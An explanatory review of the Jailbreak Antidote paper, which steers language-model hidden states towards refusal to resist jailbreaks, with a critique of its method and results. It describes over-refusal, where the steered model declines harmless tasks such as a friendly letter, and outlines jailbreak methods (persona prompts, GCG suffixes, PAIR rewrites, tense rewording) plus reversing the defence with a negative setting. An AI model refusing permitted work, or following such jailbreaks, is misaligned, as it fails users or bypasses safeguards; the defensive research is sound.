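# Jailbreak Antidote: adjusting a language model's hidden states at run time to resist jailbreaks

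## What problem does Jailbreak Antidote address?

Jailbreak Antidote is a defence for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, against prompts that trick them into answering harmful requests. Guobin Shen, Dongcheng Zhao, Yiting Dong, Xiang He and Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, posted the paper describing it in October 2024 and published it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. While the model runs, the method adds a fixed list of numbers to about 5% of the model's internal state, which makes a refusal more likely. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's trained weights. One setting scales these numbers, so whoever runs the model can immediately make it more or less cautious.

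### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, usually by giving them harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes such a model answer a harmful request anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play persona that supposedly has no rules. Others append a string of near-gibberish that a search algorithm has tuned against the model, or have a second language model rewrite the request until a version works. Sometimes putting the request in the past tense is enough, because training produces refusals for the phrasings it covers, and those refusals do not reliably carry over to other phrasings of the same request. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists suffixes, persuasive rewrites, multi-turn conversations and obfuscation among the attacks that still work on frontier models, the most capable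 ones available.

Making a model refuse more readily is an obvious defence against jailbreaks, but it also causes over-refusal, in which the model turns away some harmless requests. This happens because nothing inside the model lines up exactly with harmfulness, and a question about how to kill a frozen computer program looks a little like a violent one. Shen and colleagues saw over-refusal in their own method. On two Llama 3 models from Meta (8 and 70 billion parameters), turning the setting up made more replies to ordinary, harmless tasks open with a phrase such as "I cannot", and the quality of the answers fell. At the highest setting in their worked example, the model declined to write a letter of congratulation.

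### The older defences and what they cost

Most of the defences that Shen and colleagues wanted to improve on work by checking or altering the prompt.

- A perplexity filter measures how improbable the prompt's wording is for a language model and blocks prompts that score too high. This needs only one extra pass over the text and catches gibberish, but attacks in ordinary sentences get through. A harmless prompt that fails the filter may get no answer at all, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, pointed out.
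- Paraphrasing has a language model reword the prompt first, in the hope that the attack does not survive. The user waits for the extra text, and the new prompt may no longer ask quite the same thing.
- Self-reminders add sentences to the prompt that tell the model to behave responsibly. The model has to process those tokens (words or pieces of words) with every query, and Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, note that such instructions sometimes make a model refuse normal requests.
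- In-context examples put several harmful requests, each with a refusal, in front of every user query. Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed this. It costs more tokens than a reminder, since each example is a small conversation.
- Smoothing runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, so the cost grows with the number of copies.
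- Safety fine-tuning retrains the model on curated examples. It adds nothing to the cost of a query, but the training is expensive and fixes the level of caution until somebody trains the model again.

Smoothing exploits a weakness in attacks that use machine-made suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that inserting 10% more characters into these suffixes, or overwriting a stretch of that length, cut their success below 1%. Their defence garbles a share of the characters in each copy of the prompt. In the formal version in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the method returns a jailbroken answer if more than a chosen share of the copies produced one, so it depends on the attack failing in most of them. Garbling also makes ordinary questions harder to answer well, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and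 colleagues, 2024) alters the copies in ways that keep their meaning.

The criticism about computational overhead and inflexibility applies to some of the six defenses more than others. In Shen and colleagues' timings, both smoothing methods took much longer per query than Jailbreak Antidote, and fine-tuning is hard to adjust once done. A self-reminder is a few sentences that an operator can delete at any time, but there is no obvious way to use it to increase caution by, say, 20%.

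### Hidden states and the last token

A language model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the token's hidden state. Leaving out some details, Yu and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is an update that brings in information from other tokens (attention), and m(l) is an update from a small network that works on one token at a time. Each layer adds to a running total. If somebody adds one more vector to the total at layer 15, every later layer works with the changed sum.

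In these models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its reply from that state. To test whether the last token was the right one to examine, Shen and colleagues compared every token's hidden state, at each layer of four models, with the vector that their method adds. Harmful and harmless prompts differed most at the last token.

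In a chat model, the software wraps the user's text in a template, so that last token is normally one of the template's closing markers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token of the user's text grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with the harmless ones. Removing the closing markers made the models refuse harmful requests much less often, which led Zhao and colleagues to suspect that refusal forms at those markers. A method that works at the final position is therefore probably acting more on refusal itself than on any internal estimate of harm.

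### Where activation steering came from

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs, without retraining. The technique predates 2024, with forerunners from 2020 and 2022. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early general statement of it. The method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts one from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions from GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it.

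Two months later Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, replaced the single pair with a set of prompts and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They also tested the idea on jailbreaks, and this is probably the earlier work closest to Jailbreak Antidote. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to compute a harmfulness vector for Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Adding the vector raised the share of harmful instructions that the model refused from 16% to 81% under an attack with a machine-generated suffix. It also lowered the share of harmless instructions that the model followed, with no attack present, from 94% to 86%.

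Plain addition pushes every prompt's hidden state in the same direction, so Zou and colleagues preferred a conditional rule that pushes the state further in whichever direction it already leans. The conditional rule did somewhat better, with the model refusing 83% of the time under the suffix attack and following 88% of harmless instructions when there was no attack. Jailbreak Antidote uses plain addition, so over-refusal is the main concern.

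Steering remains appealing for much the same reasons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists among its advantages that it needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds little computation at run time. Researchers still propose new steering defences, such as *TERM* (2026).

### The premise: jailbreaks move the hidden state

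Steering can undo a jailbreak only if the jailbreak changes the hidden states in a detectable way. Shen and colleagues used a set of plots to argue that it does. They ran harmless prompts, harmful prompts and two kinds of jailbreak (machine-made suffixes and machine rewrites) through Llama-3.1-8B. They then plotted the last-token hidden states with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. At layer 4, the harmless and harmful prompts overlapped, while the attack prompts formed separate clusters, perhaps because of their odd style and syntax. In deeper layers, the harmless and harmful prompts separated, and the attack prompts lay between them. Shen and colleagues concluded that an attack moves the hidden state of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. If so, moving it in the opposite direction should restore the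 refusal.

A t-SNE plot can suggest such a layout but does not measure distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same plot, with perfectly separated clusters, can come from data with strong clusters or from data with almost none. A point's position between two clusters in the plot is therefore weak evidence of where it lies in the model's hidden states. Shen and colleagues also drew arrows on their plots to mark the safety direction, the vector their method adds. These arrows should be read with the same caution, because t-SNE distorts the space and a straight line in the hidden states has no fixed equivalent in the plot.

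Evidence other than the plots also shows that hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts. *JailbreakLens* (2024) distinguished the two with several types of probe (small classifiers that take hidden states as input), so that the result would not depend on one technique. The vector that Zou and colleagues computed sorted new instructions with over 90% accuracy. The claim about where attacks move a prompt is less certain.

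Yu and colleagues measured how jailbreaks change a model's hidden states. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests on three models and kept the attacks that worked. For each layer, they averaged the change that an attack made to the last-token hidden state and compared it with the refusal direction, which is the mean hidden state for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had shown that adding this vector makes models refuse even harmless requests. All four kinds of attack shifted the hidden state against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict. The match was partial, since on two of the three models the cosine similarity stayed well below 1, the value for identical directions. Attacks therefore change other things too.

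In their next, more convincing experiment, they reset the component along the refusal direction to its average value for the same requests without an attack, and left everything else unchanged. All four kinds of attack then succeeded far less often. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, likewise found that they could raise or lower a model's resistance by strengthening or weakening certain patterns in its hidden states.

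This supports the premise better than the cluster plots do, but Yu and colleagues restored a known value on prompts they knew were attacks, whereas Jailbreak Antidote adds the same vector for every prompt, including harmless ones. Choosing a better vector may not keep the model from refusing some harmless prompts. Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, has found that many directions can produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals, and steering along any of them gave the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

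Evidence also suggests that jailbreaks work in different ways. Zou and colleagues could still tell harmful from harmless instructions over 90% of the time when a jailbreak was attached, even one that usually succeeded, so the attack had not made the request look harmless inside the model. Chua and colleagues separated the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal on Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Shen and colleagues' plots. Persona prompts lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Requests disguised as code lowered both. Machine rewrites lowered the harmfulness signal, and the model answered even though the refusal signal stayed active.

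That last case is a problem for a defence that pushes towards refusal. It also seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that rewrites moved the hidden state against the refusal direction. The token position may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the user's turn. If that means the last token of the user's own text, not of the template, their "refusal" direction would be close to what Zhao and colleagues call harmfulness.

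## How does the method work, and is 5% of the hidden state enough?

Before deploying a model with Jailbreak Antidote, the operator computes a safety direction and a mask for each layer to be steered. At run time, the software adds the same masked vectors to the model's hidden states for every prompt. Shen and colleagues reported that the preparation took 54 seconds for Llama-3-8B and a little over five minutes for Llama-3-70B, on one or two data-centre GPUs.

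### From prompts to a push

1. Run a set of harmless prompts and a set of harmful ones through the model, and record the last token's hidden state h at each chosen layer. Shen and colleagues used a public collection of instructions by Long Phan. They left out jailbreak prompts, so that they would not fit the vector to the attacks in their tests.
2. At each layer, subtract the mean hidden state h̄ from every recorded state and compute the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each entry and how each pair of entries varies together. With N prompts in all, it is C = (1/N) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ.
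3. Take the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. This is the first principal component, the direction along which the recorded states vary most. It has length 1, and it serves as the safety direction d.
4. Build the mask m, a list of ones and zeros as long as d. An entry of m is 1 where the matching entry of d, ignoring its sign, is among the largest k%, and 0 elsewhere. Shen and colleagues settled on k = 5% after preliminary experiments. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so about 205 survive.
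5. At run time, replace the hidden state with h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and α is the scaling factor. (This m is the mask, not the network update m(l) in the earlier formula.)

The model then continues its computation from h′. A positive α pushes it towards refusal and a negative α pushes it away, so anyone who controls α can also use the formula as an attack. Shen and colleagues give the example of a past-tense question about explosives. At first, the reply has a 0.63 chance of opening with "OK" and a 0.32 chance of opening with "Sorry". Moving the hidden state far enough along d changes these chances to 0.02 and 0.97.

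A made-up hidden state with ten entries shows the arithmetic. Suppose that

d = (0.80, −0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05)

with k = 20% and α = 2. The mask keeps two of the ten entries, 0.80 and −0.50. The minus sign doesn't matter for the selection, but it stays in the vector. The software therefore adds 1.6 to the first number of the hidden state, subtracts 1.0 from the second and leaves the other eight alone. The squares of the two kept entries sum to 0.89, and the squares of all ten sum to almost exactly 1, so the mask has kept 89% of the squared length. The push has a length of 1.89. Without the mask it would have been 2.00, so in this example the mask hardly changes anything.

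Since d has length 1, α is the length of the unmasked push, measured on the scale of the model's hidden states. That scale differs a lot between models, so an operator can't reuse a good value of α from one model on another. Shen and colleagues looked for the range of α in which each model still wrote coherent text. The upper limit was 0.5 for Llama-3-70B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. The range was not always symmetric around zero. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, it ran from −8 to 4.

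### What principal components can miss

Steps 2 and 3 don't use the "harmful" and "harmless" labels, so shuffling the labels wouldn't change the resulting vector. The vector captures the difference between the two groups only if that difference is the largest source of variation in the hidden states.

For two groups of equal size there is an exact version of this. Let δ be the mean hidden state of the harmful prompts minus the mean of the harmless ones. The overall mean lies halfway between the two, so each group's mean is δ/2 away from it, and the covariance splits into two parts:

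C = W + ¼δδᵀ

Here W is the average covariance within the groups. The other term adds variance ¼|δ|² along δ and none at right angles to it. If W is the same in every direction, the first principal component lies exactly along δ. But prompts within each group also differ in topic, style and much else, and the component can follow one of those differences instead.

Suppose the two means are 4 units apart, which contributes a variance of 4 along δ, and the prompts within each group add a variance of 1, for a total of 5. If the prompts also vary in style, independently and at right angles to δ, with a standard deviation of 3, the variance along the style direction is 9. The first component then follows style and carries no information about harm. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate converge more closely on the style direction. Unequal groups make the problem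 worse, because the factor ¼ becomes p(1−p), where p is the share of harmful prompts, and that product is largest when p is one half.

In the deeper layers of the models that Shen and colleagues tested, d probably did not follow style. Comparing hidden states with d separated harmful from harmless prompts at the last token, which would be odd if d had followed style. This is less certain for shallow layers. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in the cluster plots, so δ may be small there and the first component may reflect something other than harmfulness.

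The refusal direction, which several other steering methods use, avoids the problem because it is a difference between group means. If the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, this difference estimates δ. Variation within the groups adds noise that averages out as the number of prompts grows. Neither vector can separate harmfulness from other consistent differences between the two prompt sets, such as sentence length or typical verbs. Shen and colleagues did not test the two vectors against each other.

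Principal components also have no natural sign. If d is an eigenvector of C, so is −d, with the same eigenvalue, and the software returns one or the other arbitrarily. At a layer with the wrong sign, a positive α would push the model towards answering, and pushes at different layers could partly cancel. So someone still has to use the labels to choose the sign at each layer. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's fixes the sign automatically.

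### Missing details, and a possible implementation

Shen and colleagues do not specify how they set the sign, which layers they steered, or whether they adjusted the hidden states of generated tokens as well as the last prompt token.

The choice of layers affects both the strength and the quality of the push. Pushes at successive layers add up, so a value of α means little without the list of layers. For example, if the software steers 12 layers with α = 0.5 and the directions at those layers are similar, the pushes sum to about 6.

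The paper's formula covers only the last token of the prompt. If the software adjusts the hidden state only there, the adjustment directly affects the first token of the reply, and it affects later tokens only through attention to that position and through the words already written. If the software also adjusts the hidden state at every generated token, it could reduce the quality of long, harmless answers more, but it might also stop a model that has already started to comply with a harmful request.

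Code would settle these points, but neither the paper nor the poster that Shen and colleagues presented at ICLR links to any. The closest thing is PandaGuard, a library for testing jailbreak attacks and defences that Shen, Zhao, Zeng and others described in 2025. The project page, Beijing-AISI's *PandaGuard*, lists JailbreakAntidote as one of 13 defences. The documentation, PandaGuard's *panda_guard.role.defenses package*, has no module of that name, but it has one called RepeDefender whose options closely match the paper: Phan's prompts, principal components, the last token, and a mask that keeps either the largest k% of entries or a random selection. The random option suggests a connection, because Shen and colleagues ran the same comparison.

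If RepeDefender is the code behind the paper, or a close relative, it fills all three gaps:

- **Layers.** By default, it ranks the layers by a measure of significance and steers the top 37.5%, which would be 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B.
- **Sign.** The file that computes directions, Floyed's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), uses the labels. At each layer it checks at which end of the component the prompts with the target label tend to fall, and sets the sign to match.
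- **Tokens.** The file that applies the push, Floyed's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec* (2024), adds the vector at every token position by default, in the prompt and the reply alike. That is a broader intervention than the formula in the paper.

The file headers are dated September 2024, a month before the paper appeared, which is consistent with RepeDefender being the code for Jailbreak Antidote. But the project page lists representation engineering as a separate defence, and RepeDefender may be only that. Its default settings also differ from the paper's: k is 0, and a template puts a safety reminder before the user's prompt, which Jailbreak Antidote is supposed to leave unchanged. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to guess, so two careful reimplementations could get different results at the same α.

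### Does the mask do anything?

Shen and colleagues found that d has a few large entries and many small ones across the layers of six models. They concluded that safety-related information sits in a small part of the hidden state. To test this, they varied k and compared two scores. The defence success rate (DSR) is the share of harmful prompts for which a judge model finds no successful jailbreak. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the defended model's answer to the undefended model's on harmless tasks, so 50% means no change.

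| Entries kept | What Shen and colleagues reported |
| --- | --- |
| Top 0.5% | No meaningful gain in safety |
| Top 1% or 5% | A better balance between DSR and win rate |
| All (100%) | Win rate drops sharply |
| A random k% | Worse than the top k% in the vast majority of cases |

Jailbreak Antidote concludes that adjusting 5% of the hidden state is enough and that adjusting all of it does damage. Elsewhere, though, it describes the two as nearly identical in performance, and the abstract calls the 5% adjustment "as effective as modifying the entire state". It is hard to see how adjusting the whole state can perform the same as adjusting 5% and also sharply lower the win rate.

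The two statements probably rest on different comparisons, although the paper doesn't offer this explanation. The sharp drop comes from charts that compare values of k at the same α. The formula never rescales the vector after masking, so at the same α the full vector shifts the hidden state further than a masked one. A larger shift raises caution and lowers the win rate whether or not the extra entries are harmful in themselves.

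How much longer depends on how concentrated d is. Even in a vector with no special structure, whose entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 5% of entries hold about 28% of the squared length, because squaring gives large values more weight. The table below gives the length of the push for such a vector, as a fraction of the full push at the same α.

| k | Squared length in the top k% | Push length, top k% | Push length, random k% |
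| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The lengths in this column could partly explain all the ablation results. The top 0.5% might fail because the push is too short, not because it changes too few entries. Random entries might do worse because a random 5% gives a push less than half as long as the top 5%. The real d has a longer tail than a normal distribution, so its top entries hold larger shares than these. Shen and colleagues show the tail in boxplots but don't report the shares.

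The paper's own result loosely limits how much of d's squared length the top 5% of entries can hold. If they held nearly all of it, as in the ten-entry example, the masked and full vectors would be almost the same, and swapping one for the other could hardly cause the sharp drop in win rate. Unless the small entries are unusually damaging, a good part of d must lie outside the top 5%.

A fair comparison has to hold something other than α fixed. One could rescale every masked vector to the same length, or adjust α until each version reaches the same DSR and then compare win rates. Shen and colleagues come close to the second option by plotting win rate against DSR, with one line for each value of k and α varying along it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the lines for 5% and 100% nearly coincide, which is the basis for the "nearly identical" statement. In similar plots for several models, they report a better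 balance at 1% and 5%, so the mask may help a little on some of them.

Even these plots aren't a clean test, because the paper gives one range of α for each model rather than one for each k, with 20 values sampled within it. A short masked vector may never reach a high DSR inside that range, while the full vector may pass through its useful settings in two or three steps.

Still, the equal-DSR comparison supports the modest claim that adjusting 5% of the entries can work about as well as adjusting all of them. It gives much less support to the idea that sparsity protects the model's usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B at least, an operator could apparently drop the mask, lower α and get much the same result. The mask doesn't noticeably reduce computation either, since adding 4,096 numbers takes very little compared with the rest of a layer's computation.

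### Is safety information really sparse?

A push on 205 entries could change the model's behaviour even if its safety information were spread across many more. If d follows δ, most pushes that overlap with d will move the hidden state some way towards the refused prompts. With a normally distributed d, the masked vector moves the state only 28% as far along d as the full vector does. To cover the same distance, α has to be about 3.6 times larger, which makes the push 1.9 times as long as the full vector, with the excess at right angles to d. Near-equal performance then suggests that the method works with a fairly crude copy of d, which is useful to know but does not show that the safety information is sparse.

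Large entries in d may also have little to do with safety. Step 2 doesn't standardise the hidden state, so an entry that varies widely across all prompts can get a large weight in d even if the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is small relative to that variation. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before choosing the top 5% would show whether the same entries are still selected.

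A more basic problem with counting changed entries is that the count depends on the coordinates. In coordinates with one axis along d, the full, unmasked push changes only one of 4,096 entries. In most other coordinates, the masked push would change nearly all of them. Sparsity in the model's own coordinates is therefore meaningful only if those coordinates are. Methods based on sparse autoencoders assume they are not, and look for sparsity in a learned set of features instead. The next layer also mixes the whole hidden state, so the push has probably affected almost every entry after that layer.

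Research had already suggested by 2024 that a small part of a model handles safety. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Boyi Wei et al.) looked for weights that matter for refusals but not for general ability. Removing these weights, about 3% of the total, badly damaged safety but left other abilities mostly intact. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Jianhui Chen et al.) found that copying the activity of about 5% of neurons from a safety-trained model into a version without that training restored about 90% of the safety performance.

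The 3% figure refers to weights, and the two 5% figures refer to neurons and to entries of the hidden state, so they are not directly comparable. Shen and colleagues also call the entries of the hidden state "neurons", but the neurons that Chen and colleagues studied are units inside the small network that each layer applies to one token at a time. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 of them per layer, and each active neuron adds to the whole hidden state, so a handful can change all 4,096 entries. Weights are the fixed numbers that training produces, and 3% of an 8-billion-parameter model is about 240 million of them. Safety could depend on a small share of the weights or neurons and still be spread evenly across the hidden state, or the reverse.

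The experiments also support different conclusions. Safety failed when Wei and colleagues removed certain weights, which suggests that the model needed them. Chen and colleagues restored safety by adding something to the model, as Jailbreak Antidote also does, so both show only that a small change is enough to improve safety. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the weights they had identified did not stop later fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals, because the fine-tuning changed other weights instead.

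## What did the authors' tests show?

Shen and colleagues tested Jailbreak Antidote on nine open chat models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and jailbreaks succeeded less often on all of them. On eight of the nine, a judge model rated the answers to ordinary requests at least as highly as before. The safety gains are too large to be noise, but several choices in the tests probably make the exact figures too favorable.

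### The set-up

The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Shen and colleagues used the harmful half and applied ten attacks to it:

- five persona prompts from the website jailbreakchat.com, such as "AIM" and "Better DAN";
- GCG, which appends a suffix tuned with the model's gradients;
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works;
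- a prompt tuned by random search;
- rewording in the past tense, and rewording in the future tense.

Each defence faced about 1,000 attack prompts per model, and the main defence success rates (DSR) are averages over the attacks. The six rival defences were a perplexity filter, paraphrasing, self-reminders, in-context examples, SmoothLLM, and SemanticSmoothLLM, a variant of SmoothLLM that preserves the prompt's meaning. Llama-3.1-8B did the rewording for any defence that needed a helper model.

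The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions. Llama-3-70B judged both safety and helpfulness. It was also one of the nine models tested, so it graded some of its own answers.

### The scores

SemanticSmoothLLM was the strongest rival on safety, so the table puts it next to Jailbreak Antidote. All figures are percentages.

| Model | DSR, undefended | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, SemanticSmoothLLM | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, SemanticSmoothLLM |
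| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2 | 71.8 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 29.2 | 71.8 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 | 95.5 | 81.9 | 51.6 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 99.4 | 88.1 | 53.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 78.0 | 86.6 | 51.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 | 100 | 83.9 | 53.5 | 34.0 |
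| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 |

SemanticSmoothLLM has the higher DSR in four of the nine rows. Its lead is a clear 8.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.3 points on Gemma-2-9B, which is about the sampling error of one such score. However, its win rates in those four rows were about 27% to 34%, so the judge usually preferred the undefended model's answer, which most operators would not accept in a general-purpose chatbot.

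The perplexity filter kept win rates close to 50%, but it never changed the DSR by more than 2.5 points in either direction. This is unsurprising because most of the ten attacks are written in ordinary sentences.

The family and version of a model seem to matter more than its size, and Shen and colleagues don't explain why. In the table, Qwen-2-7B did slightly better than Qwen-2-72B, a model ten times its size, and Llama-3-8B came within a point of Llama-3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 points lower than Llama-3-8B, though the two are the same size. These results give little support to the authors' suggestion that larger models benefit more because they have more capacity to encode safety information.

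#### Two rows with the same numbers

The rows for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B almost certainly result from a copying mistake. The models come from different companies and one is about three times the size of the other, yet their DSRs match to the decimal, both without a defence and with each of the seven defences. Their win rates also match, except for a 0.1 difference with the perplexity filter. The duplicated DSRs appear in both the 2024 preprint and the published version, which also repeats them in a second table of win rates adjusted for answer length.

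One of the two models therefore has no known DSR, and a reader can't tell which. The safety results cover eight models, and SemanticSmoothLLM does best on three of them. The mistake also weakens the argument about size, because Shen and colleagues use these two models as their examples of small or old models that benefit less. Without those two, the average DSR over the remaining seven models is 59.9% with no defence, 80.4% with SemanticSmoothLLM and 89.2% with Jailbreak Antidote.

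#### Models with extra safety training

Shen and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned for safety. One was a Llama-3-8B trained by "short-circuiting", which disrupts the model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful text. The other was a Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse even after the first words of a harmful answer.

| Model | DSR, no added defence | DSR with Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate with Jailbreak Antidote |
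| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 99.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, short-circuited | 77.0 | 99.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 78.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 64.2 | 83.6 | 48.6 |

Steering beat fine-tuning in both pairs. Combining the two on Gemma-2-9B gained 5.5 points over steering alone, but on Llama-3-8B steering alone left little room for improvement. SemanticSmoothLLM again matched steering on the fine-tuned Gemma, with a DSR of 83.9%, but had a much lower win rate.

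### Running cost

Jailbreak Antidote took 40 seconds to five and a half minutes to prepare. With it, models took 0.97 to 1.04 times as long to answer AlpacaEval prompts as they did undefended, which is no real difference. On the attack prompts they took 0.79 to 0.98 times as long, because refusals are shorter than full answers, not because the models computed faster.

The preparation time covers the vector and the mask, but not the search for a good α. If Shen and colleagues ran each of their 20 values through all 1,000 attack prompts and all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, they generated 36,100 replies per model, and a judge had to assess most of them. An operator could use far fewer replies but would still spend much longer on the search than on computing the vector. Fine-tuning would normally take even longer.

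### Turning α up and down

Raising α increases the DSR, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Shen and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with three prompts: a request for a hateful letter to a colleague, a question about how people used to write such letters, and a request for a friendly letter to the same colleague.

| α | Hateful letter | Past-tense question | Friendly letter |
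| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Refuses | Answers | Writes it |
| 0.14 | Refuses | Offers historical background | Writes it |
| 0.28 | Refuses | Refuses | Writes it |
| 0.51 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The model firmly refuses both harmful prompts and still writes the friendly letter at only one of the four settings, 0.28. A fairly small change in the setting can take it from stopping a jailbreak to refusing to write a friendly letter, but we can't tell from one example how wide the useful range is in general.

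A negative α lowers the DSR below that of the undefended model, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge as a potential vulnerability. This matters little when a company hosts the model itself, because users can send prompts but can't change α. But someone who runs their own copy of an open model can leave the defence out, or reverse it by making α negative.

### What counts as a jailbreak

The judge rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak. Its instructions reserve that score for replies that "fully violate guidelines and comprehensively answer the task". A reply that gives most of a harmful procedure but omits a step might get an 8, which would count as a successful defence in the DSR. An incoherent reply would also count as a successful defence.

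This rule also applies to the undefended model, so it raises every DSR in the table, but it could still favour some defences over others. Steering that makes harmful answers vaguer without stopping them can lower many ratings from 10 to 8, which would raise the DSR as if the model had refused. The reply at α = 0.14 in the example above may be such a case, since the model gives background information instead of refusing. Steering that is too strong also makes text incoherent. Keeping α within each model's coherent range limits this problem but doesn't rule it out near the edges. Reporting the average rating, or the share of replies rated above 5, would have shown how much the threshold matters.

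The choice of judge also affects the scores. For its PandaGuard benchmark, Beijing-AISI kept the ten-out-of-ten rule and gave identical instructions to three judge models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B). The three agreed only moderately, and differed more over malware and economic harm than over sexual content or harassment. A simpler judge that looks for refusal phrases counted many more successful attacks. Its agreement with the three models was between 0.07 and 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Beijing-AISI warned that relying on a single judge may be misleading, and the Jailbreak Antidote scores come from a single judge.

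In the Jailbreak Antidote tests, between 31% and 71% of attacks succeeded on the undefended models. In the PandaGuard benchmark, which used the same 100 requests and the same threshold, Beijing-AISI singled out DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B as weak because more than 20% of attacks succeeded on them without a defence. The models, the attack prompts and probably the judge all differed, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a defence success rate (DSR) of 95% means little outside the test that produced it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that, across the field, small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable set-ups can make it impossible to compare defences fairly.

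### Does the defence really improve ordinary answers?

The win rate with Jailbreak Antidote is above 50% in eight of the nine rows, which would mean that steering towards refusal slightly improves answers to harmless requests. That would be odd, because the win rate falls as α rises.

Chance explains most of the differences from 50%. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is at most about 1.8 points, so a model whose answers hadn't changed would usually score between 46.5% and 53.5%. Every win rate in the table is in that range, though Llama-3-70B's is right at the edge. The 47.4% for Gemma-2-9B is also in that range, so the one apparent loss is no more certain than the gains.

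The perplexity filter can only block prompts, so it can't improve an answer. But its win rate was above 50% in seven of the nine rows, and reached 52.2% on Llama-3-8B. Whatever raised the filter's win rate, whether randomness in the replies or some bias in the judge, can presumably raise Jailbreak Antidote's scores as well.

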